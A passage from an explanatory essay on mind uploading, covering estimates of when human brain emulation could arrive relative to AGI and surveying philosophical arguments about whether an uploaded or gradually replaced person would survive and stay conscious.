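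| Human brain emulation, if it ever arrives | 2064 (median) | Sandberg |
| Human brain emulation | 2125 (median) | Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues |

Legg and Hassabis work for a company that sells AI. The events in the table also differ in difficulty, and minimal AGI would not necessarily be superhuman. But even Erdil's date is earlier than the most optimistic date for a human emulation. Predicting that emulation will come first requires combining a slow forecast for AI with a fast one for neuroscience.

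### How much human-level AI would help

A gap of decades assumes that people keep doing most of the research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, emulation would probably still take a year or more, because much of the work is physical. The memo relies on the AI model Claude for many of its calculations, so its figures are best treated as rough arithmetic.

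At current speeds, the best expansion microscopy method would take one microscope 900,000 years to image a human brain. Faster microscopes exist, but their images are not yet sharp enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine the faster optics with the sharper method, about 16,000 microscopes, costing about $4 billion, could image a brain in a year. More microscopes would speed up the imaging, but the chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

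AGI would also have to work out the learning rules. Its experiments would require growing neurons, stimulating them and then destroying them to see what had changed. Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature. Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary, but a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Detailed molecular simulations might replace most of these experiments, but with present methods each simulated measurement costs at least a thousand times as much as a real one.

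The memo allows three to twelve months for the learning rules, two to four for testing the whole process on mice, and two to four for scanning a human. These stages mostly have to happen in order, because scanning destroys the brain and an important protein that wasn't stained beforehand can't be stained later. The stages add up to at least seven months and at most twenty. The minimum is slightly more than the six months that the memo gives as its most optimistic total.

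Some of the other figures also look optimistic compared with the 2025 report and Schons's essay. The memo says that 20 electron microscopes "took roughly four years" to scan a mouse brain. The report includes no such scan, and its largest mouse sample is a single cubic millimeter. The memo's claim closely resembles the Wellcome Trust's projection. The $4 billion estimate for microscopes is far below the figure of about $100 billion for a first human map in Schons's essay, which simply multiplies the mouse price by a thousand. Finishing the scan in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, which factories would have to build while the other work was going on.

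The estimate for the learning rules is the least certain. Zanichelli and colleagues do not know which biological details an emulation needs, and they want to find out by studying worms, fish and flies before anyone attempts a mammal. The memo assumes AI could settle this within a year, largely through experiments on neurons in dishes. Most of these corrections would lengthen the wait for uploading. The strongest reason to expect a shorter wait is that very capable AI might invent a method nobody has thought of. The memo's author doubts this, because any method would have to extract petabytes of information from deep inside a brain.

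### What could change the order

AI is already making emulation cheaper. PATHFINDER, a specialized tool rather than a general intelligence, helped cut the expected cost of mapping a mouse brain from billions to perhaps a few hundred million. More tools like it could speed up emulation before AGI arrives. Schons expects AI to provide "extraordinary acceleration" in places but doubts that it will speed up the whole process equally, because chemical reactions and delicate work on tissue take time regardless of the software.

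If Legg is right about AGI and the memo is right about the year or so that follows, someone could emulate a human brain around 2030. That would be long before any date in the table for human emulation and fifteen years before Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI. Emulation would still come after AGI, though with a much shorter gap, because it would depend on help from AI that had already caught up with people.

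Enough early funding could allow mind uploading to arrive before superhuman AI. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons thinks $100 million could pay for a serious attempt at emulating a brain with under a million neurons. The LessWrong dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses a much more ambitious proposal, which the dialogue's organizer considered "huge if true".

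The memo estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because AGI would soon redo most of the work. New laboratories also take years to set up, so if AGI is less than five years away, the money would achieve almost nothing. The memo says that spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars, would make a real difference, but that such funding is unlikely to arrive in time.

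Pausing AI development is the most direct way to make mind uploading arrive before superhuman AI, and how long the pause would have to last depends on when it begins. If governments stopped AI at roughly its present level, the pause would need to last at least the twenty years or so that Schons's optimistic forecast implies for emulation. If they let AI reach human level and stopped it there, researchers could use it to work on emulation, and one or two years might be enough. The second plan is riskier because it relies on everyone holding back just when the next step in AI has become easiest. The memo gives about a 1% chance that the world both agrees to a pause and has a real use for emulations, but this figure is only the product of two 10% guesses.

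People could also wait for uploading by having their brains preserved when they die, as Altman has arranged to do. If the preservation were good enough, waiting fifty years would be no worse for them than waiting five. This might save individuals even if uploading doesn't arrive before superhuman AI. But a preserved brain can't do anything while AI overtakes humanity, and whoever is in charge afterward would decide whether to upload it.

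## Whether an uploaded or rebuilt person would be the same person

Suppose that Altman dies, technicians preserve his brain well, and someone eventually runs an emulation of it that is conscious and has all his memories. Either Altman has woken up after a long gap, or he died decades earlier and someone new remembers his life. Asking the emulation would not help, because it would claim to be Altman in both cases. The preservation premise holds for this kind of uploading only if Altman has woken up, or if it does not matter which of the two happened. Whether an emulation could be conscious at all is a separate question, and answering it would not settle whether the emulation is Altman.

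Even a perfect likeness would not settle whether an uploaded or rebuilt person is the same person as the original. Philosophers call two white billiard balls that are exactly alike qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball, which is numerical identity. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) observes that people who worry about their own future are worrying about numerical identity. In *Mind Uploading*, an extract from a 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin's experiences are just like his, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even if the twin lived on.

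### Parfit's teletransporter

In the best-known story about this, from Parfit's book, a man on Earth enters a cubicle and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal takes the recording to Mars in three minutes, and a machine there builds a body from new matter. The person who steps out remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip from shaving that morning. Some people think the man has traveled to Mars by the fastest available method, while others think he died on Earth and a replica has taken his place.

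After several years of such trips, the man tries a new scanner that leaves his body intact. He walks out of the cubicle and complains that it isn't working. The attendant says that it is working, and that he can soon speak to himself on Mars over the intercom. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. His replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish the book he is writing. The man finds this much less comforting than he would have expected.

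In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a machine on Mars builds a copy of a man who is still alive on Earth. It seems obvious that they are different people, since when the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing. But the machine did exactly what it did on all his earlier trips, when his body on Earth was destroyed. If it made a different person this time, perhaps it did on those trips too.

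### Four accounts of survival

On the organism view, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal is alive. On the brain view, a person lasts as long as enough of their brain exists and works, so if surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, she would go with it.

Other philosophers think a person survives as long as there is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* distinguishes two versions of this view. The narrow version requires the person's own brain to carry the chain forward, so it implies the same conclusions about uploading as the brain view. The wide version allows any cause, including a scanner and a computer. Some people think survival depends instead on a soul, or on some other fact beyond those about bodies and mental states.

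| Account | Scan destroys the brain | Scan leaves the brain intact | Gradual replacement | Scan destroys the brain, two copies start at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same organism | Death | Survival in the original body | Survival while the body lives | Death |
| Same brain | Death | Survival in the original brain | Survival if the new parts become part of the same brain | Death |
| Psychological continuity, wide version | Survival | Disputed, because two people continue the chain | Survival | Disputed, for the same reason |
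| Soul or further fact | Depends on where the soul goes | Probably survival in the original body | Depends on whether the soul stays | At most one copy is the person |

Weber points out that the usual version of the organism view does not treat the brain as essential to the animal, so a person could survive the gradual replacement of their whole brain with an artificial one. On this view, Moravec's patient would still die, because the old body dies at the end of the operation.

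### Two copies of one person

Only the wide psychological view clearly allows a person to survive a scan that destroys the brain, and the case of two copies is a serious problem for it. Suppose a scanner destroys Ruth's brain, and technicians use the recording to start one copy of her in Oslo and another in Nairobi. The argument, which Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, calls the branching problem, runs as follows:

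1. If a scan and a computer are enough for Ruth to survive, the Oslo copy is Ruth.
2. The technicians made the Nairobi copy from the same scan in the same way, so it has just as good a claim and is also Ruth.
3. If the Oslo copy and Ruth are one person, and the Nairobi copy and Ruth are one person, then the two copies are one person.
4. But they are two people. One can be asleep while the other is awake.
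5. So a scan and a computer are not enough for Ruth to survive.

This conclusion also applies when there is only one copy. The technicians in Oslo do the same work whether or not anyone makes a second copy in Nairobi. If their work doesn't bring Ruth to Oslo when there are two copies, it is hard to see how it could when there is only one.

The usual reply is that a person survives only if they have a single successor. Ruth would live on in one copy, but if there were two, she would be dead and both copies would be new people. This avoids the contradiction, but Olson finds it arbitrary, since the computer in Nairobi has no effect on the one in Oslo. The reply also implies that a harmless scan could be fatal. If Ruth got up from the scanner and went home while a copy of her started in Oslo, neither the woman who went home nor the copy would be Ruth. Olson adds that Martians might secretly be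 scanning him as he writes, in which case he could cease to exist mid-sentence and nobody would notice, not even the person who finished the sentence.

A supporter could add that when the original body is still there, the person stays with it. Philosophers call this a closest-continuer theory. It gives the sensible answer about Ruth's trip home, but it makes her survival in Oslo depend on whether a body somewhere else is still alive. A woman can become a widow without knowing it because her husband has died far away, but whether she will be alive tomorrow does not seem to depend on distant events in that way.

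Supporters of branching identity accept that Ruth continues as both copies. Michael Cerullo, who proposed one version of this view, starts from brain surgery. People can lose a hemisphere and carry on as themselves. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy, each half of the brain can seem to have its own mind, although researchers dispute how deep the division goes. Cerullo argues that if either half alone could continue the person, both do so when both remain. An essay from Carboncopies takes the same view of uploading and rejects the assumption that the original stream of consciousness stays in the brain while a new one begins in the computer.

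Ruth cannot be numerically identical with two people, so supporters of branching must mean something else when they say she continues. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the distinction between a type and its tokens, as when one novel exists in many printed copies. This view is consistent, but it would not have helped the man with the failing heart. Even if he continues on Mars, the frightened man talking into the intercom on Earth is about to die.

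### Parfit's answer

Parfit accepts that neither copy would be Ruth, but denies that this is bad for her. According to the lecture notes *What Matters in Survival*, he thinks we should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which normally accompany identity. When they occur without it, as in Ruth's case, we don't need identity. Ruth has the same relation to the Oslo copy that she would have had if it were the only one. Parfit concludes that being "destroyed and Replicated is about as good as ordinary survival", and he applies this even to the man in the Branch-Line Case.

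Olson tests this by imagining that he has been kidnapped. His captors will scan his brain without harming him and use the recording to create a conscious copy in a computer. They will then let him choose whether they torture him or the copy. If the copy had everything that matters in survival, a completely selfish person ought to be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the copy, and he suspects that most people would agree.

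Most people probably would. But Parfit would expect this reaction, since it is the one he is trying to change. No one has ever lived on outside their own body, and our feelings about survival developed without any such cases. Olson admits that he is "not very confident" and may be wrong about what is in his own interest. Still, his test shows that accepting Parfit's view means giving up a very strong conviction. Someone deciding whether to upload would have to give it up before the scan, and could not check afterward whether that was right.

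### One percent a month

Chalmers argues for the optimistic conclusion, that an uploaded person would be the same person, by imagining a gradual replacement. Suppose doctors replace one percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, and he stays conscious throughout. After one month he is surely still Dave, and the same seems true after two months and after three. By the hundredth month his brain is entirely artificial, and if each month's Dave is the same person as the last, he is still Dave.

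Someone who rejects this would have to say that one of the replacements killed Dave. The doctors could then repeat the procedure in smaller steps, down to single neurons, and the critic would have to say that losing one neuron can kill a person. Neurons die all the time, so on that view we might all have died several times already. The critic could instead say that Dave survives a little less with each replacement. Chalmers replies that our brains also replace their matter over the years, and nobody thinks this is slowly killing us.

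He also has a more direct argument. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt Dave's stream of consciousness. If nothing interrupts the stream from one moment to the next, it remains a single stream throughout, and a single stream means a single person.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive replacement over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over several hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds should be different. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced in an instant, which is very close to destroying it and starting a copy. An argument that began with harmlessly replacing one percent of the brain therefore ends up supporting the view that a person would survive teletransportation.

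The same chain of reasoning can also run in reverse. Anyone who is sure that instant replacement is death can reason from there to replacement over seconds, then over hours, and conclude that slow replacement is death too. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both because they think the same problems arise for each. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, whose argument Weber discusses, are optimistic, and they also think that either both methods preserve the person or neither does.

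Chalmers is undecided. He counters his own argument with a case in which a scan leaves Dave's brain intact and a computer runs a digital copy. It seems natural to say that Dave is the one with the body, so the copy is someone else, and destroying the body would not turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers finds both arguments plausible, but they cannot both be sound. He instinctively leans toward optimism, though he would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would be happy to choose it over an increasingly slow biological life.

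### Why speed might matter

Olson doubts that anyone believes a person could survive gradual uploading but not uploading all at once. Weber finds that view reasonable. A car is still the same car after mechanics have replaced its parts one by one over twenty years. But if they throw everything away on Monday and assemble the same model from new parts on Tuesday, the owner has a different car. According to Weber, the difference is that a lasting object has to be the main cause of its own later states, which philosophers call immanent causation.

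Weber illustrates the difference between gradual and sudden replacement with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an established part of the whole. If one part is replaced per unit of time, then after ten units 97 parts are established and three are new. At five per unit, 85 are established, and at ten per unit, 70. If everything is replaced at once, no established parts remain to continue the old object. Gradual replacement would therefore slowly turn one brain from tissue into silicon, while a scan would destroy one brain and start another.

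This is a good answer to the claim that speed can't make a difference, but nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would need to become part of a brain. If it took a few milliseconds, replacement within minutes might be slow enough. There is also no obvious point at which replacement becomes too fast, and Weber accepts that some cases may be borderline. People find borderline cases much harder to accept about their own survival than about cars.

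If Weber is right, gradual replacement also offers less than people usually want from uploading. Suppose Dave's brain is now entirely artificial, and he wants to travel by radio or keep a backup. Sending a recording of his mind to another machine would still be a scan and a copy, however slowly his brain had been replaced. Engineers could repair his artificial brain, but he would still have only one, and he would die if it were destroyed.

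Moravec's patient is reassured in a different way, by feeling no difference at any step. Mark Gubrud, who writes about emerging technologies, answers that a bomb can kill someone too quickly for them to feel anything, and that "Death does not require our ability to perceive it". Chalmers expects that partly uploaded people would soon convince their families that they had survived. They probably would, but they would be just as convincing if they had not survived.

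### Sending a person as information

Olson thinks the puzzles about copies arise from a deeper problem, which is that people are material things. A material thing can exchange all its matter gradually, as a living body does, but not all at once, and nobody can send a stone or a dog by telegraph. If a person is an animal or a brain, scanning may destroy it or leave it unharmed, but does not turn it into information and move it into a computer.

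Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern rather than particular pieces of matter. The atoms in a body change constantly, but the pattern lasts, like the one water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from one of Schneider's books, Schneider calls this view patternism and tests it on the novel *Mindscan*. Its hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He looks forward to his new life, but after the scan he is still in his own body with the tumor, while the android, which has his pattern, leaves to enjoy its future.

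Schneider concludes that having the right pattern is not enough, and suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake's path leads from the scanner to a colony for the dying on the moon, so under this condition the upload would not be him, and no one could survive by being scanned and uploaded. Kurzweil's comparison of a person to a stream supports Schneider, because the stream's pattern lasts while new water gradually flows past the same rocks. Reproducing the ripples exactly in another river would not move the first stream there.

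Patternists could answer that Jake and the android are one person, in the way that two volumes can be one book. Olson replies that a pattern in this sense never changes. The pattern of words in *Moby-Dick* is the same in every copy and has no thoughts, whereas people fall asleep, wake up and change their minds. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, likewise argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity. Gubrud complains that transhumanists say they don't believe in souls but keep finding new words for something that leaves the body and carries the person with it.

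Corabi and Schneider also argue that uploading would leave a gap between the end of the brain and the start of the computer, and that material things cannot have gaps in their existence. Olson agrees that uploading fails but says he can't follow their argument. Parfit describes a gold watch that lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. It was the same watch when it came back, though perhaps no watch existed during that month. This is believable because all the pieces were on the shelf. Uploading transfers none of the brain's matter, and that seems to be a bigger obstacle than the gap.

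Olson also imagines two societies with a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica about his philosophy, because it thinks Wittgenstein has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein himself back to life to attract visitors. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan. If Altman's contract promises Altman himself and not a replica, it is hard to say what the company would do differently to keep that promise.

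### How philosophers answered

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question about whether a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. Fifty-four percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person would die, 27.5% accepted or leaned toward the view that the person would survive, and 18% gave some other answer.

That is two to one against survival, but some who chose death may have thought the emulation would not be conscious. The survey's question about a teletransporter that uses new matter mostly avoids this doubt, because the traveler ends up with a living brain. On that question, 40% chose death, 35% survival and 25% something else. Assuming the copy is conscious, then, philosophers are close to evenly divided.

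Philosophers' answers largely follow from their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who held a psychological view thought teletransportation was survival and 22% thought it was death. Among those who held a biological view, 12% chose survival and 70% chose death. Among those who believed in a further fact, 33% chose survival and 47% chose death. In 2020, the psychological view was the most popular at 44%, compared with 19% for the biological view and 15% for a further fact.

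Someone deciding whether to upload might reasonably treat an even split among philosophers as a reason not to be confident either way, though a vote doesn't measure the chance of survival. For a dying woman, even a modest chance of waking up in a computer could be worth taking, since she has almost nothing to lose. A healthy thirty-year-old with fifty years ahead of her would risk all of them. If she cared only about her expected number of years and put her chance of surviving at one half, she should upload for anything over a hundred years of digital life. But she could also wait and take the same gamble when she was dying and had little to lose.

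The risk looks different for humanity as a whole. When an operation kills half its patients, the other half survive and everyone learns the odds. With uploading, if one theory of identity is true of everybody, either all the patients survive or none do. Nobody would find out which, because the uploads would report success either way. If there were a 50% chance that the optimists were wrong, universal uploading would have a 50% chance of killing everyone who took part. If they were wrong, more people would die the more fully the scope premise held.

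### Which routes the preservation premise allows

Brain interfaces are the easiest case. Arbaugh still has his brain, body and memories, so he is the same person on every account of personal identity. The same is true of someone whose living brain is modestly enhanced, though a long series of large changes raises separate problems.

The person survives gradual replacement on the psychological view, on the organism view for as long as the body lives, and on the brain view if Weber is right. The person survives having their brain scanned and destroyed only on the wide psychological view, and only if nobody makes a second copy or copying turns out to be harmless. Unfortunately, researchers are working toward scanning and destroying the brain. Gradual replacement would need devices that could learn each neuron's job in a living head and take it over. Chalmers thinks that reviving a preserved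 brain would be like waking someone from a coma, which would avoid the difficulty. But nobody can revive a chemically preserved brain, so Altman would probably have to rely on the scan.

On Parfit's view, the premise holds for every route, because it requires only that each step keep what matters, and a good enough copy does. But his view also implies that ordinary survival is only about as good as being destroyed and copied, which many people had taken for death. Parfit welcomed this implication, and in a section of his book called "Liberation From the Self", he writes that his own death seemed less bad to him once he had changed his mind.

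Kurzweil promises people that they will themselves live on. On Parfit's view, that means their memories, intentions and character carry on, which can happen to a greater or lesser degree. Ruth's copy would carry on nearly all of hers. Her daughter, who remembers many of the same events and means to finish some of her work, already carries on a little. Anyone convinced by this view would have less reason either to fear being scanned or to want it.

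## Whether replacing brain parts with AI components could end consciousness

Chalmers imagined doctors replacing one percent of Dave's brain each month, and stipulated that Dave stayed conscious. Suppose instead that Dave's experience faded with each operation. Because the artificial circuits do the same job as the tissue, he would go on working, laughing at jokes and telling the doctors he felt fine. After the last operation, he would no longer be conscious. His family couldn't tell, and perhaps he couldn't have told either while it was happening. Schneider, in Nautilus, calls someone in this state a "zombie", a term from philosophy.

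If replacing brain parts with AI components ended consciousness, the preservation premise would be false for anyone who thinks consciousness is part of what matters. The failed operation would still look like a success, as a failed upload would.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives two arguments that replacing brain parts with AI components would not end consciousness. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Both arguments are about functional organization, which consists of a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. Two systems are functional duplicates if they share this organization in enough detail to behave alike in every situation. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons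 is probably detailed enough.

The fading qualia argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of Dave could exist and have no experience at all.
2. Doctors could turn Dave into that duplicate by swapping his neurons for chips one at a time. Each chip responds to every input exactly as its neuron would have, so Dave's organization and behavior never change.
3. Dave starts with rich experience and ends with none, so it either vanishes at one particular swap or fades along the way.
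4. If it vanished at one swap, a single neuron would make the difference between a whole field of experience and nothing. No known law of nature has a break like that.
5. If it faded, there would be a halfway stage. At a basketball game, the halfway Dave would see washed-out pink where he used to see bright red, and the shouting crowd would be a distant rumble. He would still sincerely say that the colors were vivid and the noise was loud. He would be thinking as clearly as ever and be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
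6. Both possibilities are very hard to believe, so the silicon duplicate is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers's argument may resemble the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, but it doesn't assume that small steps are always harmless. He accepts that consciousness can fade gradually, as it does when someone falls asleep. But a drowsy person's thinking fades too, while Dave's thinking doesn't fade when he is halfway through the replacement.

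Even if the duplicate were conscious, it might see blue where Dave sees red. Chalmers argues against this possibility with the dancing qualia argument. If the change from red to blue happens over ten equal stages, at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. Doctors install the silicon circuit for that stage beside Dave's own tissue, with a switch between the two. Whenever they flip the switch, the apple on his desk changes color for him. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of his brain, so he never reacts. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could pay full attention to such a change and miss it. In 1995 he thought this argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but he now prefers the fading qualia argument, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

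Chalmers concludes that, under the actual laws of nature, any functional duplicate of a conscious being has the same experiences. He considers this the most plausible view but doesn't claim to have proved it. His argument depends on the assumption that a clear-thinking, attentive person can't be hugely wrong about their own experience. He also leaves open whether anyone could make a silicon duplicate of a brain. If silicon can't do what neurons do, he writes, his principle "does not even come into play".

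### Whether someone could fail to notice

John Searle described the same operation very differently in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, in a passage Chalmers quotes. The patient knows his experience is shrinking as the chips go in. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could be having these horrified thoughts. The patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and Searle doesn't think the chips are having the thoughts. This seems right, and it means nobody needs to fear being conscious but unable to control what they say. But the argument doesn't rule out the patient's experience fading without him feeling any alarm.

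Ned Block objects that something is wrong with Dave halfway through the replacement, because his introspection is misfiring. Chalmers says that Dave is in good order because his organization hasn't changed. Mogensen reports that Block thinks this assumes what the argument was meant to establish, that organization is all that matters. Schwitzgebel (2010) makes a similar point about the switch in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. If the signals reaching the front of the brain are the same either way, it isn't absurd to think that introspection would miss a real difference.

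Chalmers replies to these objections that if experience depended on the brain's molecular details, the colors we experience might be changing now without our noticing. The molecules in a living brain change constantly while its neurons go on doing the same jobs.

Mogensen tries to avoid both fading and sudden loss by supposing that consciousness is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue, much as water is H2O and not just any clear liquid. As chips replace Dave's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Halfway through, there would be no fact about whether Dave was having his original vivid experience, but he would definitely not be having a dimmer one, so he would not be mistaking pink for red. The proposal is consistent, but it implies that there might be no fact about whether a man who says he has a headache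 feels anything.

### What a chip might lack

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that experience could disappear while behavior stayed the same. On this theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's physical parts act on one another as a single whole, measured by a number called Φ (phi). A feed-forward network, in which signals travel in only one direction, has a Φ of zero. Yet *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that such a network can reproduce the behavior of one with feedback loops and a higher Φ.

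Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that digital computers running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), this is because the physical computer, whatever software it ran, would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own rather than form one causal whole. But the theory does not exclude silicon, and an artificial brain with physical connections very like those of a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. On this view, a patient should ask how a chip is wired, because neither its material nor its performance would show whether it could support consciousness.

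The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that anyone could make the chips in Chalmers's story, and he writes in his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle". Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the example of nitric oxide, which carries signals by drifting through cell membranes. A chip would have to detect it in an unworkable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, so a chip that fired at the same times would need something like a metabolism.

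Seth also argues that being alive matters for consciousness. He thinks what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain makes similar guesses about the body to keep it alive, and Seth suggests that emotions and moods come from these guesses. Each neuron also keeps itself alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts, which no computer does. If experience arises from this process of staying alive, a chip could handle the same information without producing experience.

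The case is suggestive, but Seth says that his objections make functionalism less plausible without disproving it. Human feelings help to regulate a living body, but that doesn't show that only living things can feel. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set firm limits on what could be conscious. And if no chip can match a neuron exactly, Chalmers's arguments can't reassure a patient with chips that he would keep feeling, but this doesn't show that he would stop.

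Functionalists have a reply to Seth's observation that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that if consciousness consists in a certain causal organization, a computer that really had this organization would be conscious, even if people called it a simulation. Besides matching the brain's behavior, the computer's internal parts would have to respond to interference as the brain's parts do. They conclude that a skeptic has to identify what the simulation is missing. Seth and Tononi both propose answers, so this reply does not refute them. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought computers could in principle have experiences, and gradual replacement was among the reasons they gave.

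### Conscious aliens

A newer argument, which UC Riverside publicized in June 2026 in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says* (2026), does not rely on duplicates. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel assume that only one galaxy in a billion ever produces a technological civilization, which they consider extremely conservative. With about a trillion galaxies in the observable universe, there would still be about a thousand species capable of complex goals, communication and cooperation. Their chemistry would vary. Life in clouds of sulfuric acid, for example, might use silicon in many of its molecules.

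Copernicus and his successors found that the Earth has no special place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel reason that we would be suspiciously lucky if, among all the species in the universe, only those with our chemistry were conscious. So consciousness can probably arise in materials very different from ours.

This is a good reason to doubt that experience requires earthly biology, but it doesn't much help someone considering a brain implant. Even if an alien has some kind of experience, a person who gets an implant might not keep theirs. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that humanlike consciousness might need something very like human neurons, and they agree with Seth that the replacement argument fails. Pober would assume that current computer chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel is open to the possibility.

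*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* argues that the presumption that aliens are conscious does not extend to machines designed to mimic superficial signs of consciousness. A chip designed to send whatever signals the rest of a patient's brain expects might be such a mimic.

### Components that do something new

A perfect copy of a neuron could help someone whose brain was dying, but it wouldn't make anyone cleverer. A component that improves memory or reasoning has to respond differently from the tissue it replaces, which changes the brain's organization. Chalmers's principle applies only when that organization stays the same, so his arguments don't directly apply to the components that people would want in order to keep up with AI.

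Chalmers's arguments still have some force when the replacement part is an upgrade. Doctors could in theory first swap a brain region for an exact silicon duplicate and then upgrade the duplicate. If Chalmers is right, the swap is harmless, so any danger would come from the upgrade rather than from silicon itself. Some changes to how a brain works, such as learning French, leave a person fully conscious, but others, such as general anesthesia, do not. Chalmers gives no rule for telling harmless changes from harmful ones, since he set out to show only that there is no danger when the brain's organization stays the same.

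Suppose a woman has a chip that does arithmetic and sends her the answers. She no longer experiences working out a sum, but this is a minor loss, much like that from using a pocket calculator. If further components planned her day, chose her words and recognized her friends, however, much of her mental life might go on without her experiencing it. Schneider observes that skilled drivers already do much of their driving without awareness. A person's experience could shrink in this way even if functionalism is true and silicon can support minds, because the new parts might not be organized in the way consciousness requires.

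The dancing qualia argument also does not rule out that a change of speed could alter experience, because Chalmers concedes that doctors can't put a much faster circuit into a normal brain and expect everything to work. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed did alter experience. Moravec's patient, who turns up his speed a thousandfold soon after the operation, would be relying on that judgment.

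An upgrade that changes how someone's brain works has the advantage that they may be able to notice if something is missing and say so. The halfway Dave can't complain, because his brain does everything it did before.

### Schneider's chip test

Schneider proposes testing whether chips can support experience by asking people who have them. In her chip test, as Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe it in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, doctors temporarily suppress a small region of the brain that may be tied to experience and have a chip take over its function. The patient then checks whether any part of their experience is missing. If so, they tell the doctors, who stop. Otherwise the doctors move on to the next region. One failure might only mean that the chip was badly made, but if engineers kept failing, there would be reason to suspect that silicon itself can't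 support experience.

If the replacement is an exact duplicate, the patient's report can't show whether the experience is still there, because the brain would produce the same words either way. Chalmers says there is no point in performing his own switching experiment, because he knows he would report a constant red. He adds that the report would make him even more convinced, but it shouldn't if he would have made it whether or not his experience changed.

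Schneider expects real chips to differ from neurons in their fine details, so the test might reveal something. If a patient said that the left side of the room had gone gray, the doctors would have a strong reason to stop. A patient's report that all is well is harder to interpret. Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine a chip replacing a brain region that normally produces feelings of thirst. When another part of the brain checks that region, the chip sends back the signal that the living tissue would have sent. After careful reflection, the patient concludes that they still feel thirsty, but they would conclude this whether or not they felt anything.

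Udell and Schwitzgebel also find the test inconsistent. Schneider would not trust a person with a fully artificial brain who claimed to be conscious, but she would trust the same person before the last few chips were installed. Those who already believe that chips can be conscious don't need the test, and those who doubt it have no good reason to believe the patient.

People with ordinary brains can be badly wrong about their own experience too. People with blindness denial have lost their sight but insist that they can see. Even healthy people overlook large changes in a scene in front of them, as Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin found in research that Seth cites. Seth concludes that a person's experience can change without the person noticing.

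Chalmers replies that people with blindness denial are not thinking normally. They make things up to cover the gap, whereas the halfway Dave is entirely sensible. This is a fair defense of his argument about duplicates, but it is less reassuring about components that work differently. Such a component might damage both an experience and the brain's ability to monitor it, which is roughly what seems to happen in blindness denial.

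The deficit would also be harder to catch. A doctor can detect when a blind patient denies being blind by asking them to read a chart. A patient with a good visual chip would read the chart perfectly, so only their own report could reveal that they saw nothing.

### What today's implants can show

Arbaugh and the man with ALS who speaks through a decoder are still conscious, but their implants only record from neurons and don't replace any. Their experience would be intact whether or not silicon can support consciousness.

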